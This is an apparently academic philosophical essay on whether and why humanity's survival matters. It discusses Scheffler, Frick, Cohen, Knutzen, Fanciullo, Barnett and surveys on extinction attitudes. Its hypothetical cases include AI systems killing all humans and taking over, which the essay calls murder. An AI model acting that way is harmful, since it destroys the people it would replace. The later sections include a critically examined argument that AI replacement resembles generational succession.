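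The difference between the attitudinal and evaluative claims affects how we judge the test cases. If an asteroid strikes without warning, nobody loses confidence in anything beforehand, so the attitudinal claim adds no harm beyond the 320 billion years of lost life. On the evaluative claim, a researcher who began a thirty-year project the week before was already wasting her time. In Childless ending, everybody knows what is coming, and their despair would make their lives worse even if it was mistaken, though in that case good company or a good argument might cure it.

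In a later book, *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler develops the idea, already present in the lectures, that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. If a man says he loves a forest but does not care whether it burns down tomorrow, we doubt that he loves it. Most of us value things that can last only if people do, such as languages, sciences and orchestras, so we have reason to want people to continue. That reason comes from attachments we already have, and we can recognise it without adding up the welfare of future people.

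People don't always want the things they value, such as a firework, to last. Some things people value also don't need humans, and someone who cares above all about coral reefs may have a reason to hope that humans disappear. Still, most people's attachments give them definite reasons to care about what comes after them. These reasons count under the reasons version of the present-only standpoint, even where an ending makes no difference to how happy people are.

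### What the commentators disputed

Frankfurt doubts that an infertile world would be as bleak as Scheffler expects, and Wolf shares some of his scepticism. Frankfurt argues that people value many things for their own sake, and that these need not lose their appeal. Four friends who play string quartets together, for example, might see no reason to stop. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios.

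Scheffler himself makes some exceptions. Relief from severe pain would matter just as much, and friendship would probably survive, although friends usually need interests outside the friendship to sustain it. A game of Monopoly might also keep its appeal, because its stakes aren't real.

In his lectures, Scheffler concludes that, in certain respects, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, but the news that no more babies would be born would cause a global one.

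Wolf and Frankfurt object to Scheffler's presenting this as a limit on our egoism. According to the philosopher Mark Johnston in Boston Review, they point out that if the end of humanity would wreck a person's life, she has a selfish reason to hope it does not come. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little. From a present-only standpoint both sides may be right, since the selfish reason concerns a person's welfare, while an attachment to humanity concerns what she has reason to care about. But the selfish reason does not extend far into the future. Johnston observes that if only an imminent end would demoralise us, each person needs humanity to last only a few more generations, and horrible global warming after that might be acceptable.

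He also objects that a precondition of everything we care about need not matter more to us than those things do. Our grandchildren would not exist without the Big Bang, but we don't care about the Big Bang more than we care about them. Scheffler anticipated something like this objection with the example of a mineral missing from our diet, which might make us lose interest in everything. He says the lack of the mineral would only be a cause, whereas the end of humanity would strike us as a reason for other things to matter less. This is a good answer to the charge that the future is a mere precondition, but it does not establish that the future matters more than our lives.

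Johnston offers another explanation for why universal death worries us less than universal infertility. We love people as mortals and have partly accepted that they will die when they are old, but we don't expect the species to die out. He takes the idea from Scheffler's own reply to Kolodny, where Scheffler stresses how far we take mortality for granted in what we value.

If the existence of unborn strangers mattered more to people than their own lives, they should consider Childless ending worse than a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but left a few thousand healthy survivors. Scheffler asks readers whether they would rather die sooner while humanity lives on, or live longer as the only person on Earth after everyone else has died at once. He would die sooner, and he suspects that many of us would too. But the longer life in his example is spent in total solitude and begins with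 the deaths of everyone you love, so rejecting it is weak evidence of how much you value the existence of unborn strangers.

In the fairer test that Johnston published in Boston Review, everyone you care about is in a prison that bombs will destroy in an hour. If you free them, they will live normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies. To stop numbers alone from deciding the matter, Johnston then supposes that the people you care about are infertile and make up half of humanity, and that if they die now, the other half will carry on for about seven generations. He admits that he does not know how he would react. Scheffler's comparison is therefore a weak basis for ranking any mass killing above a peaceful ending.

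### Meaning as a pyramid scheme

Humanity will end some day whatever we do. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because that end is billions of years away. But if humanity's end next century would make our activities pointless, it is not obvious why its end in the distant future does not.

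Scheffler thinks we need humanity to survive in good health for an indefinitely long time after us, but we do not insist that it last for ever. He does not justify this attitude, and suggests only that we cannot fit billions of years into the scale on which we judge what matters.

The philosopher Agnes Callard finds the whole picture disturbing. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a podcast conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, she complains that it makes humanity a pyramid scheme. Each generation borrows meaning from the next, and the last has nobody to borrow from. Johnston's review contains a more formal version:

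1. People can live worthwhile lives only if other people will live worthwhile lives after them.
2. There will be a last generation.
3. So the last generation cannot live worthwhile lives, and neither can the one before it, or any earlier generation.

Scheffler need not accept the opening premise. He holds that we need humanity to have a future, and a future of worthless lives would meet that need. Johnston finds this position unstable. He would find a future in which people were food for aliens, or spent all their time on reality shows, as demoralising as no future at all.

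A better escape is to deny that the dependence is all or nothing. Suppose that each generation's lives have some value whatever follows them, plus a share of the value of the next generation's lives:

v = a + b × w.

If v is the value of one generation's lives and w is the value of the next generation's, then v = a + bw, where a is the value that does not depend on the future and b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the rest depends on it. If a is zero, every generation scores zero, as Callard fears. If a is 10 and b is 0.9, the last generation scores 10, the one before it 19 and the seventh from last about 52. Earlier generations approach 100, and the hundredth from last is almost there, so on these figures an extinction that distant would barely reduce the value of present lives. Lives can therefore depend heavily on the future without being worthless, provided that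 something in them is good in itself.

The argument then depends on how large *a* is. Johnston thinks it is large, because eating, conversation, music, raising children and helping people in distress are good now, whatever happens later. Hanson makes a related point about altruism. If everyone lived only to help others, perhaps nobody would end up with anything, but people could avoid this if each also gave some weight to themselves.

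Hanson also suggests that the last generation need not know it is the last. Players in a repeated game can keep cooperating if they do not know which round will be the last. Callard is not reassured, because she suspects that distance from the end merely helps people deceive themselves. She is right if the evaluative claim is true, since a false belief in a future would then be no better than Scheffler's drug.

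Hanson also suggests, more promisingly, that people might want humanity to last for enough generations to count as a grand achievement, which an early end would prevent. Such a project can succeed, and once it has, humanity's later end takes nothing away from the people who contributed to it.

Callard and Hanson also disagree about how a last generation would behave. She expects panic and cruelty, as in James's novel. He points out that people cooperate far more in real disasters than in disaster films, and he expects a last generation to be sad but serious about finishing well. Callard replies that floods and armies give people something to unite against, while a last generation would only know that no one will come after it. Nobody has observed a society in that position, so the afterlife conjecture remains untested.

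### The same scenarios with AI successors

In a footnote, Scheffler supposes that humans are about to disappear but that a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerges on Earth. He asks whether this would restore our confidence in what we do. If we only wanted somebody to share our values, nonhuman persons who shared them would be enough, and humans who did not would be no help. He thinks we also want human beings to survive, even though we know that their values will change, sometimes in ways we would dislike. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would be as good as human survival.

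His main reason is that the new species would not give us what he calls a personalized relation to the future. People like to think that friends, children or fellow members of a group will be there after them. This makes the future seem like a party they had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers.

That doubt is fair for creatures who appear from nowhere, but AI systems that had nursed the last survivors would not be strangers in the same way. A man who dies in 2090 might feel closer to a machine that had talked to him every day for twenty years than to somebody's great-great-grandchild. Whether being remembered by it would comfort him may depend on whether he thinks it could miss him.

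Which successors would be good enough depends on the question in the title of Shiffrin's commentary, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?" If we mainly want particular things to last, such as a language or a church, successors must adopt them. If we instead want someone to exist who finds things worth caring about, machines with strange tastes might be enough.

If humanity were about to die out, Hanson would be reassured to know that aliens existed. He compares humanity to islanders who see lava coming down the hill and remember that people from another island once visited, so at least somebody will go on. But he reports that many readers of his book *The Age of Em*, which predicts a society of computer emulations of human brains, would rather everything ended than have such descendants.

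All this assumes that the successors did not cause our extinction. If AI systems instead killed everyone thirty days after your death and then built a flourishing civilisation, your children would die just as they would if an asteroid hit. Perhaps it would be some comfort that your work survived, but the successors would have murdered the people they replaced. A grandfather who would gladly have taught machines his language might regard these ones as looters. If so, the comfort that people alive today can take in having successors depends on how those successors replaced them.

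### Five projects

Cancer research would keep much of its purpose in an infertile world. The population would grow older every year, so a larger share of it would have cancer, and a treatment that arrived in fifteen years could spare millions of people. Only work that would produce results after the last patient had died would become pointless. Machine successors would make little difference, because they would not get cancer, and although they might find the biology interesting, few oncologists chose their work for that reason.

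A mathematical proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it, and the mathematician who finds it understands something new. In an infertile world, she would lose the later mathematicians who might have built on her theorem. AI successors could build on it too, perhaps better than people, so she has more to gain from them than the oncologist does. But if they could find the same proof in a second, they would not have needed hers, which some mathematicians would mind very much and others would not.

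A novelist needs readers. If births stopped tomorrow, she could still have some readers for about a century. Most novels go out of print sooner than that, so she would lose little unless she was writing for posterity. Machines could read her book and might catch every allusion in it. But if it is about growing old with someone, she may want readers who can grow old, or who can at least feel something. She might not count an unconscious machine as a reader, even if it analysed her sentences.

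Religious traditions are more vulnerable. Scheffler describes a tradition as a practice whose purpose is to preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime, so the end of humanity would defeat that purpose. A cantor, for example, might teach the melodies her grandfather taught her. Machines could store every note, as a recording already can, but her congregation would have to decide whether a machine can pray. If her faith leads her to expect to meet everyone again in heaven, she might have less to lose from the end of humanity. Scheffler warns that this belief could make people too ready to accept that end.

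Successors can do very little to fulfil people's hopes for their families. Parents want their children to have good lives, which is possible in both Childless ending and Peaceful succession. But the parents will have no grandchildren in either case, and a machine civilisation cannot give them any, however good it is. Perhaps a few parents would accept emulations of their children's brains as a close substitute.

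### Ranking the endings without counting successors

These judgments give no weight to how well the successors' lives go. Even if the machines that extend the mathematician's work feel nothing, and so have no welfare, her work still continues, as it would not in Childless ending. Peaceful succession is therefore better for her than Childless ending, and about the same for the oncologist if the medical care is equal.

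People alive today have roughly 320 billion years left to live in total. If knowing that nobody will come after them makes each year a tenth less valuable, they lose the equivalent of 32 billion good years. If it makes each year half as valuable, they lose 160 billion, four times the earlier estimate for the hardships of the last survivors. Successors who restored half of people's confidence would halve the loss.

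The peaceful endings would match the loss in Asteroid only if they made everyone's remaining years worthless. Scheffler does not go that far, since he expects friendship to go on mattering. The peaceful endings are therefore still much better than the killings for people alive today. How the peaceful endings rank against each other is less certain. Someone who feels as Hanson's horrified readers do might find the years before Peaceful succession bleaker than the years before Childless ending, and Childless ending would then be better for that person.

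The same method can produce an ugly result. If the machines carried on human science brilliantly but were miserable, people now alive who cared only about the science would be consoled. A ranking that considers only people now alive would include their consolation but not the machines' misery.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to the public. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted anyone who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

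They randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. A third version added a reminder that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction and have a long future, and a fourth described that future as better than today in every way. The table gives the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

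| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to preventing extinction (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilises people | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Kills people, with a utopian future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

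The answers to the plain version are consistent with counting deaths, since 80 per cent is four times as many as the remaining 20. The sterilisation version comes closest to Childless ending. It doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but the rise among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. Even in Britain, slightly more than half still thought the step to 80 per cent was worse. They may have cared about an empty world but objected more to forced sterilisation, which affects four times as many people in that step. A version in which everybody chose to stop having children would separate the two concerns.

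In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people more directly whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. In two American samples, 69 per cent of 185 people and 66 per cent of 251 said it would be, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in China. In each sample, 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and 21 to 27 per cent thought it neither good nor bad.

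That last group is larger than a reader of Scheffler's lectures might expect. He could reply that people take the future for granted and so do not notice how much they rely on it. He also says that by "we" he means himself and whoever else shares his attitudes, and on this evidence a sizeable minority may not share them.

In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* on Daily Nous, Torres invited philosophy students and professors to answer about fifty questions, including what they would think if humanity's end were entirely voluntary or if a new human species replaced us. One commenter complained that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people in it. Someone who thinks an empty world would be neutral and the present one is terrible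 would reject the first claim and accept the second. Another commenter often chose the neutral answer because they thought the questions called for predictions that nobody is qualified to make, so a neutral answer does not necessarily express indifference.

Results like these are relevant to a present-only standpoint if it gives weight to what people now alive want, but they measure those wants poorly. The share of respondents who hold a view does not show how much each of them cares about it. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues ranked reducing extinction risk below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, though above transport and car crashes. People's opinions are also not fixed if a short reminder about the long term can double the share who find extinction uniquely bad.

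It is harder to decide which motives should count from the standpoint of people alive today. Participants' most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Wanting progress to continue can be a personal attachment, but a duty to future generations is a concern for exactly the people this standpoint excludes. If every preference of the living counts, future people's interests are included again indirectly. If only personal attachments count, someone has to separate them from concern for future people, and respondents may not know which motive is behind their answers.

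People who call extinction bad are comparing it with human survival, so their answers do not show whether they would prefer Peaceful succession to Childless ending. To find out, a researcher could describe both scenarios to the same people, with equally comfortable last years in each, and ask which they would choose and how many months of their own lives they would give up to get it.

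## Whether humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

A man who would not mind if humanity ended may lack an attachment that other people have. But he may also be making a mistake, like a librarian who throws out the only copy of a great poem because he has never cared for verse. Scheffler's argument rests mainly on people's existing attachments. Other philosophers argue that humanity is worth preserving whether or not anyone is attached to it. If they are right, people now alive have a reason to prefer some endings to others even if none would change their own lives.

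### Frick's argument

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that more happy people would then live. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake and apart from its usefulness to anyone. His argument has four steps:

1. Humanity has final value, because of its capacities for language, rational thought and moral judgment, its art, music and science, and its sense of history.
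2. The fitting response to something with final value includes a disposition to make sure that it survives. People respond in this way to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures.
3. So we have a reason to make sure that humanity survives.
4. Someone who cherishes or protects a thing does not have to want more things of the same kind. So this is not a reason to make as many people as possible.

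A sceptic about the opening premise might point out that humanity also invented the slave ship. Frick can admit this because he thinks we have reason to preserve humanity in a flourishing state, and that this reason would disappear or be outweighed if future lives were not worth living.

The next premise is less secure, because some valuable things are meant to end. A song would not be better if it went on for ever, and someone who welcomed Childless ending might say that humanity is like the song. But Frick's examples have no natural end, and humanity seems more like a culture than a song in this respect, since nobody can say when it would be complete.

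Suppose a trillion people will ever live, all equally happy. In one history, they all live at the same time, spread over many planets, and then humanity dies out. In another, 8 billion live at a time, for 80 years each, and humanity lasts 10,000 years. If the only reason to avoid extinction is to have more happy people, neither history is better. Many people would still think something is lost in the shorter history, and on Frick's view it is, because humanity survives for much less time.

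Frick's reason for preserving humanity does not depend on the interests of people who do not exist yet. It comes from humanity, which already exists, just as a restorer's reason to save a fresco comes from the fresco, even if she never thinks about the visitors who will see it. Someone can therefore accept Frick's reason along with Narveson's slogan that we are neutral about making happy people. The reason adds nothing to the welfare version of the present-only standpoint, since humanity is not one of the people whose lives can go well or badly. But it counts under the reasons version, because the people who have the reason are alive now.

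Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour an earlier extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. If he is right, a generation that lost those attachments would also lose its best reason to prolong the species. On Frick's view, that generation would still have a reason to do so and would be failing to respond to it.

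### The forest comparison

Finneron-Burns thinks Frick's final step blurs the difference between humanity and individual humans. If we cherish humanity as a whole, we need not want more of it, but only because there cannot be more than one humanity. If we instead cherish each human being, we could cherish everyone alive, create no more people and let the species die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this.

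She compares preserving humanity to preserving a forest. Trees die, so anyone who wants to keep a forest has to plant new ones, whereas people can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza without carving a second one. Keeping humanity going likewise means making at least some new people, though how many is unclear, just as it is unclear how many trees make a forest.

The comparison corrects Frick's argument more than it refutes it. A forester replants because she wants the forest to survive, not for the sake of the saplings, and she does not have to plant as many as will fit. Frick can say that some people must have children if humanity is to survive, and still deny that 16 billion people would be better than 8 billion. A woman who does not want children can leave having them to others, as long as enough people want to. In Childless ending too few people want children, and Frick can say that something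 of great value is lost even though no child who might have been born has a complaint.

The forest comparison also applies to successors. If an oak wood slowly turns into a beech wood over several thousand years, most people would call it the same forest. If a company fells the oaks and plants eucalyptus, most people would say the old forest has gone, even if the new trees are healthier. By this standard, humanity survives Gradual change but not AI takeover. Peaceful succession is harder to classify because it resembles a wood where the oaks die of old age, nobody replants them, and eucalyptus grows in the gaps.

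### When survival is not enough

Finneron-Burns's three cases of a ruined but surviving species also bear on what makes humanity valuable. In Last Man Standing, where the surviving couple can never rebuild the population, a classical utilitarian has to say that two good lives are better than none, but Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was.

The Stupid Virus, which destroys everyone's ability to reason, is more awkward for Frick. He thinks that humanity is valuable because of what it can do, and after the virus it can no longer do those things. Anyone whose reason for preventing extinction is the loss of art and science should therefore not prefer the virus to extinction. (There would still be every reason to treat the survivors kindly, since they could suffer.)

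Finneron-Burns uses the case of Hell on Earth, where every human life is wretched, to ask whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or only part of what makes it valuable. She thinks Frick should accept on either reading that extinction would not be bad in that case. But the readings differ if the misery is temporary. If a worldwide tyranny made everyone wretched for fifty years and then fell, the first reading would imply that humanity ended when the tyranny began and that the people who lived under it did not belong to humanity. It is much more natural to say that humanity survived. There would also have been a good reason to keep it going, because it could recover.

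Finneron-Burns nevertheless includes flourishing in her definition of humanity, along with human bodies, reason and culture. She includes bodies because of a case in which people have copied their minds onto computers, or AI systems have become conscious. These machines make discoveries, enjoy culture, feel emotions and live longer than we do, without disease or physical pain. If humanity were only a set of capacities and achievements, it would continue in the machines. People who valued humanity for those capacities would then have no objection to the end of *Homo sapiens*, and might even have reason to hasten it if the machines' lives were better.

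By her definition, humanity ends in this case even if the machines can do everything people can. This has a strange implication: if copying preserves a person's memories, values and consciousness, perhaps everyone alive could move into a computer and survive the end of humanity.

Finneron-Burns includes bodies because it can matter to us which species does these things. That reason depends on our relation to humanity, so it points to a different kind of value from Frick's final value, which does not depend on who is doing the valuing. A visiting alien could recognise the value Frick describes, but it would not share Finneron-Burns's reason to prefer humans to equally capable machines.

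Frick imagines that people continue to exist, but each generation starts from nothing and never learns that earlier ones existed. The species survives, he thinks, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Machines that had read all our books would have our history but not our biology. If the connection between generations matters as much as Frick's example suggests, it isn't obvious that the humans he imagines would be better heirs than the machines.

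### Cohen and the better replacement

A successor might be better than us. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that people can value a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it, either as the particular valuable thing it is or because of its special relation to them.

In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should have left *David* alone. The special relation is clearest in a bride's attachment to her wedding dress. A more expensive dress would be no substitute, because she did not get married in it.

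The argument for the bias is that a thing with intrinsic value deserves to be cherished, and cherishing it requires that one would have reason to regret its destruction as such. People who care only about the amount of value in the world never have that reason. If someone smashes a vase and replaces it with a better one, such people have nothing to regret.

At most, this shows that we should be sorry when something better replaces something good, and we could be sorry and still make the exchange every time. But it would be odd to cherish something and never act differently because of it. Cohen's conclusion is also modest, since he accepts that a good enough replacement can outweigh the bias, though he thinks we should mourn what we have lost even then.

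Even if the machines in Peaceful succession would write better music than we do and treat one another better, for Cohen this would not be enough to make the exchange a good one, because humanity already exists and the machines do not. They would have to be better by some margin, which his bias towards existing value does not specify. But once a machine civilisation existed and had value, the same bias would count against destroying it to make room for something better, even a revived humanity.

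The bias gives no reason to object to the machines themselves. If Michelangelo had enough material left over to carve Eve without touching *David*, a conservative would be glad to have both. People could likewise build AI successors and still have children. In Peaceful succession, humanity ends because people stop having children, so a conservative should object to that part of the story.

Consequentialists can explain these cases differently. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that they can treat historical significance as a source of final value, which would make *David* more valuable than the new Eve partly because of its history. Pugh and colleagues give an example that supports this explanation. Michelangelo finishes Eve and immediately thinks of an even better sculpture that he could make only by destroying Eve. Destroying Eve seems much less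 objectionable than destroying *David*, though Eve also exists and is valuable.

If history explains the bias, humanity has a strong claim for now, because it has existed for about 300,000 years. But the claim might weaken, since a machine civilisation that lasted a million years would have a long history of its own. A consequentialist could also count our history as valuable and still find that the machines' advantages outweigh it. Sass allows that there may be stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create them, which would restore some of the bias.

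Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with two explanations of the conservative intuition and defends a third, object-affecting conservatism. This view parallels the person-affecting views that leave out possible people. A statue loses something when someone smashes it, which cannot happen to a statue that nobody carved. Likewise, humanity could lose its existence, but a machine civilisation that we never built would lose nothing.

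Cases of gradual change test how much of humanity the bias protects. Cohen calls it ghastly for a man to replace his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He also would not want genetic engineers to remove all of our bad features, because some of them help make humans the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues doubt that this supports a sweeping objection to enhancement and argue that it might even favour changes that preserve what is valuable in people. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher goes further and argues that people may need biomedical enhancement to maintain the values they now live by. If so, a conservative could accept altered bodies to keep those values.

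### Unfinished projects

Humanity may be worth preserving because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon for this reason, and Knutzen (2023) develops his remark in *Unfinished Business*. Knutzen offers this as one of several reasons why extinction would be bad, and he does not base it on the happiness of future people.

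A project can provide such a reason only if it is already under way and has a goal that is valuable in itself. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature that people can get closer to. He assumes that art has no comparable goal. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It may be good for people to keep painting, but painting is not a task that anyone could complete.

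Knutzen also leaves out moral goals such as ending hunger. People who exist ought to have enough to eat, but that is not a reason to make sure that people exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

He compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they do not live to see. A technician who calibrates a telescope this year might likewise share in a discovery in 2300. That gives her a reason of her own to care about what happens then, and this reason can count under the reasons version of the present-only standpoint. But Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to care mostly about one's own small contribution. People can also want humanity to understand nature because that would be a great achievement, whoever accomplishes it.

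Knutzen writes of later human beings carrying the baton, and adds that the value does not depend on which people carry it or on whether any particular person finds the work meaningful. Nothing in this seems to rule out AI successors carrying it, but they would probably have to meet two conditions. First, they would have to understand what they found, because the goal is understanding rather than a collection of correct equations. If understanding requires consciousness, unconscious machines could store a complete physics and still leave the project unfinished. Second, they would have to take up our project. Aliens who worked out the same physics long ago have not completed human science, but machines that learned from our journals and pursued our open questions might complete it.

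AI takeover is like a relay race in which the last runner kills the rest of the team and carries the baton over the line. If the project's value lies in a shared achievement, the team has hardly won. If it lies in the understanding itself, the AIs may have completed the project, and AI takeover is better than AI annihilation in that one respect. Knutzen's account is compatible with either view.

Capable machines could also weaken this reason while humans are still here. Knutzen accepts that extinction would no longer be bad in this way if humanity had no valuable projects left to complete. If AI systems finished physics and biology within fifty years, people would have fewer unfinished projects as reasons to continue. They would need new projects or other reasons, such as Frick's.

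Knutzen is sceptical of Kaczmarek and Beard's appeal to the sacrifices that past people made for posterity. Whether machines could make a sacrifice worthwhile seems to depend on its purpose. An astronomer who ruined her eyesight cataloguing stars for later astronomers might be content for a machine to use the catalogue. But if a farmer wore himself out draining a marsh so that his descendants could eat, successors who do not eat would not fulfil his purpose.

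### How much weight humanity can have

Frick, Kaczmarek and Beard all hold that humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that such views cannot plausibly explain how much weight this extra value has.

He begins with a choice between extinction and an endless future in which every life is miserable. Nearly everyone should prefer extinction, so humanity's extra value cannot outweigh unlimited misery. He then imagines two milder futures, one in which every life is barely worth living and one in which every life is just short of worth living. He expects defenders of extra value to say that the first is better than extinction and the second is worse. But we can turn the first into the second by changing one life at a time, so at some point humanity's survival must stop being better than extinction.

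Suppose that there will be 100 billion future lives. Each good life counts as +1 and each bad life as −1, and humanity's survival has an extra value V. Survival is then better than extinction if

V + G − H > 0,

where G is the number of good lives and H the number of bad ones. If V is 2 billion, survival stops being better when 51 billion lives are bad and 49 billion are good. If V is 10 billion, it stops at 55 billion bad lives, and if V is 60 billion, at 80 billion. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose among such figures.

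A defender could say that survival stops being better than extinction as soon as the bad lives outnumber the good. But then the extra value makes a difference only when good and bad lives exactly balance. In the example, V could be no more than 2, the difference one life makes when it changes from barely good to barely bad. Fanciullo thinks this is too little to be what philosophers call humanity's final value.

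This part of the argument overlooks the possibility that the extra value is large while human lives are good on balance and zero when they are not. It would then rarely affect a comparison with extinction, but it could decide a comparison with successors. Suppose a human future would have a total welfare of 5,000 and a machine future 6,000. If humanity's survival is worth another 2,000 while its members are doing well, the human future is better. It would be odd for the whole 2,000 to disappear because of one slightly bad life, but the value could instead shrink gradually as human lives got worse.

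Fanciullo considers the reply that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, but imprecisely equal to it. Einstein and Bach might be imprecisely equal as geniuses, since one more paper by Einstein would not make him the greater. Fanciullo answers that at some point a future must still go from being imprecisely equal to extinction to being worse, and any choice of point again looks arbitrary.

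The best reply is that most serious comparisons are similarly imprecise. A city may be right to spend ten million pounds repairing its cathedral and wrong to spend ten billion, though nobody can name the exact sum at which the answer changes. This imprecision doesn't mean the cathedral is worth only what its visitors would pay. Fanciullo concedes that the extra value may be real and its weight unknown to us. He still prefers to count welfare alone because that view always gives a clear answer. But a clear answer is of little use if it is wrong, and a view that counts only total welfare implies that the two histories of a trillion happy people are equally good.

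The present-only standpoint gives no weight to the welfare of future people, so Fanciullo's preferred view then provides no reason to care whether anyone comes after us. The view that humanity has final value cannot replace it without qualification, because that view alone might favour continuing a wretched humanity for ever. Its defenders have to say, as Frick does, that a flourishing humanity is what is worth preserving. Future welfare then matters as a condition of humanity's value rather than as a total.

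People who think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake also have to weigh that value against the lives of people alive now. Finneron-Burns points out that what is good for humanity can be bad for individual humans, for example if preventing disastrous climate change meant giving up a great deal of present comfort. If keeping humanity going shortened everyone's life by a week, most people would probably think it worthwhile, but many would not if it shortened their lives by thirty years. No theory of humanity's value yet sets the point between the two at which the loss becomes too great.

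### Ranking the six cases

The table covers only what is valuable about humanity's survival according to each view. It leaves out the years of life that people alive today would lose.

| View | What has value | Childless ending, Asteroid and AI annihilation | Peaceful succession and AI takeover | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finneron-Burns | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Lost | Lost | Lost once our descendants are no longer human |
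| Cohen | The particular valuable thing that exists, or that we are attached to | Lost | Lost, though a much better successor could outweigh the loss | Depends on which features change |
| Frick | Humanity, because of its capacities | Lost | Lost, unless machines can continue humanity | Probably preserved |
| Knutzen | Progress on shared projects | Unfinished | Possibly finished | Possibly finished |
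| Kaczmarek and Beard | Making past sacrifices worthwhile | Many sacrifices partly in vain | Depends on what each sacrifice was for | Mostly preserved |

Finneron-Burns includes the species in what she values, so for her a machine successor improves neither a peaceful ending nor a violent one. Frick values humanity for capacities that machines might share, and a machine civilisation with those capacities would presumably have final value of its own. But his argument gives us a reason to preserve valuable things, not to create new ones, so it gives no reason to prefer Peaceful succession to Childless ending unless the machines count as a continuation of humanity. Cohen can prefer Peaceful succession because he gives some weight to new value, but he would still rather keep humanity than replace it with something slightly better.

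If what matters is exercising the capacities themselves or completing projects, Peaceful succession is better than Childless ending, provided that the machines have the right capacities or take up the right projects. AI takeover is also better than AI annihilation in this respect, which many people will find hard to accept. Timing matters too, because Childless ending would leave people more than a century after the last birth to make discoveries, while Asteroid would stop all research at once.

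Even so, only someone with an extreme view of science would rank AI takeover above Childless ending, because people now alive would lose 320 billion years of life in the takeover. Knutzen claims only that unfinished projects have some independent weight, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh them.

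## Whether replacement by AI is like the passing of a generation

Almost everyone who was alive in 1910 has died. The people who replaced them hold views on religion, sex and empire that would have shocked them. Each of those deaths was a loss, but nobody thinks humanity suffered a catastrophe when one generation gave way to the next. So if humanity is worth preserving, it must be something that can survive the death of everyone alive at a given time. Some writers on AI go further and conclude that machines could take our place much as our grandchildren will.

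The AI researcher Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he would be happy to give AIs with values unlike ours some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values. In 2025 he developed the comparison in an essay about why people want to delay AI. Together with what Hanson has written on the subject, it gives the following argument:

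1. Everyone now alive will die, and others who do not exist yet will take their place.
2. Those others will have values of their own, which will differ more and more from ours as generations pass.
3. The deaths are bad, but the arrival of new people with different values is not a further catastrophe.
4. If AI systems took our place without killing anyone, they too would be newcomers with different values, and would differ from our descendants only in what kind of being they are.
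5. Preferring one kind of being to another for its own sake is a bias towards our own species.
6. So the arrival of AI successors, without any killing, would be no more a catastrophe than the arrival of the next generation.

Barnett mainly objects to comparing AI to an asteroid, because he thinks AIs that took over would carry on civilisation, which an asteroid could end. He suspects that people who treat the two alike care about the human species as a genetic category, and not only about individual people or civilisation.

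He writes that it would be a moral disaster for all existing humans to die, even if the AIs that replaced us mattered as much as we do. So his argument supports treating replacement as morally equal to an ordinary human future only when the machines kill nobody, which is true of Peaceful succession but not of AI takeover.

Barnett blurs this at one point. He coins the word "shumanity" for the people alive today and asks whether their extinction by AI would be much worse than the natural cycle, since everyone dies in both. It plainly would be for anyone with decades left to live. His question is harder if it concerns only what comes afterwards, which is the subject of most of his essay.

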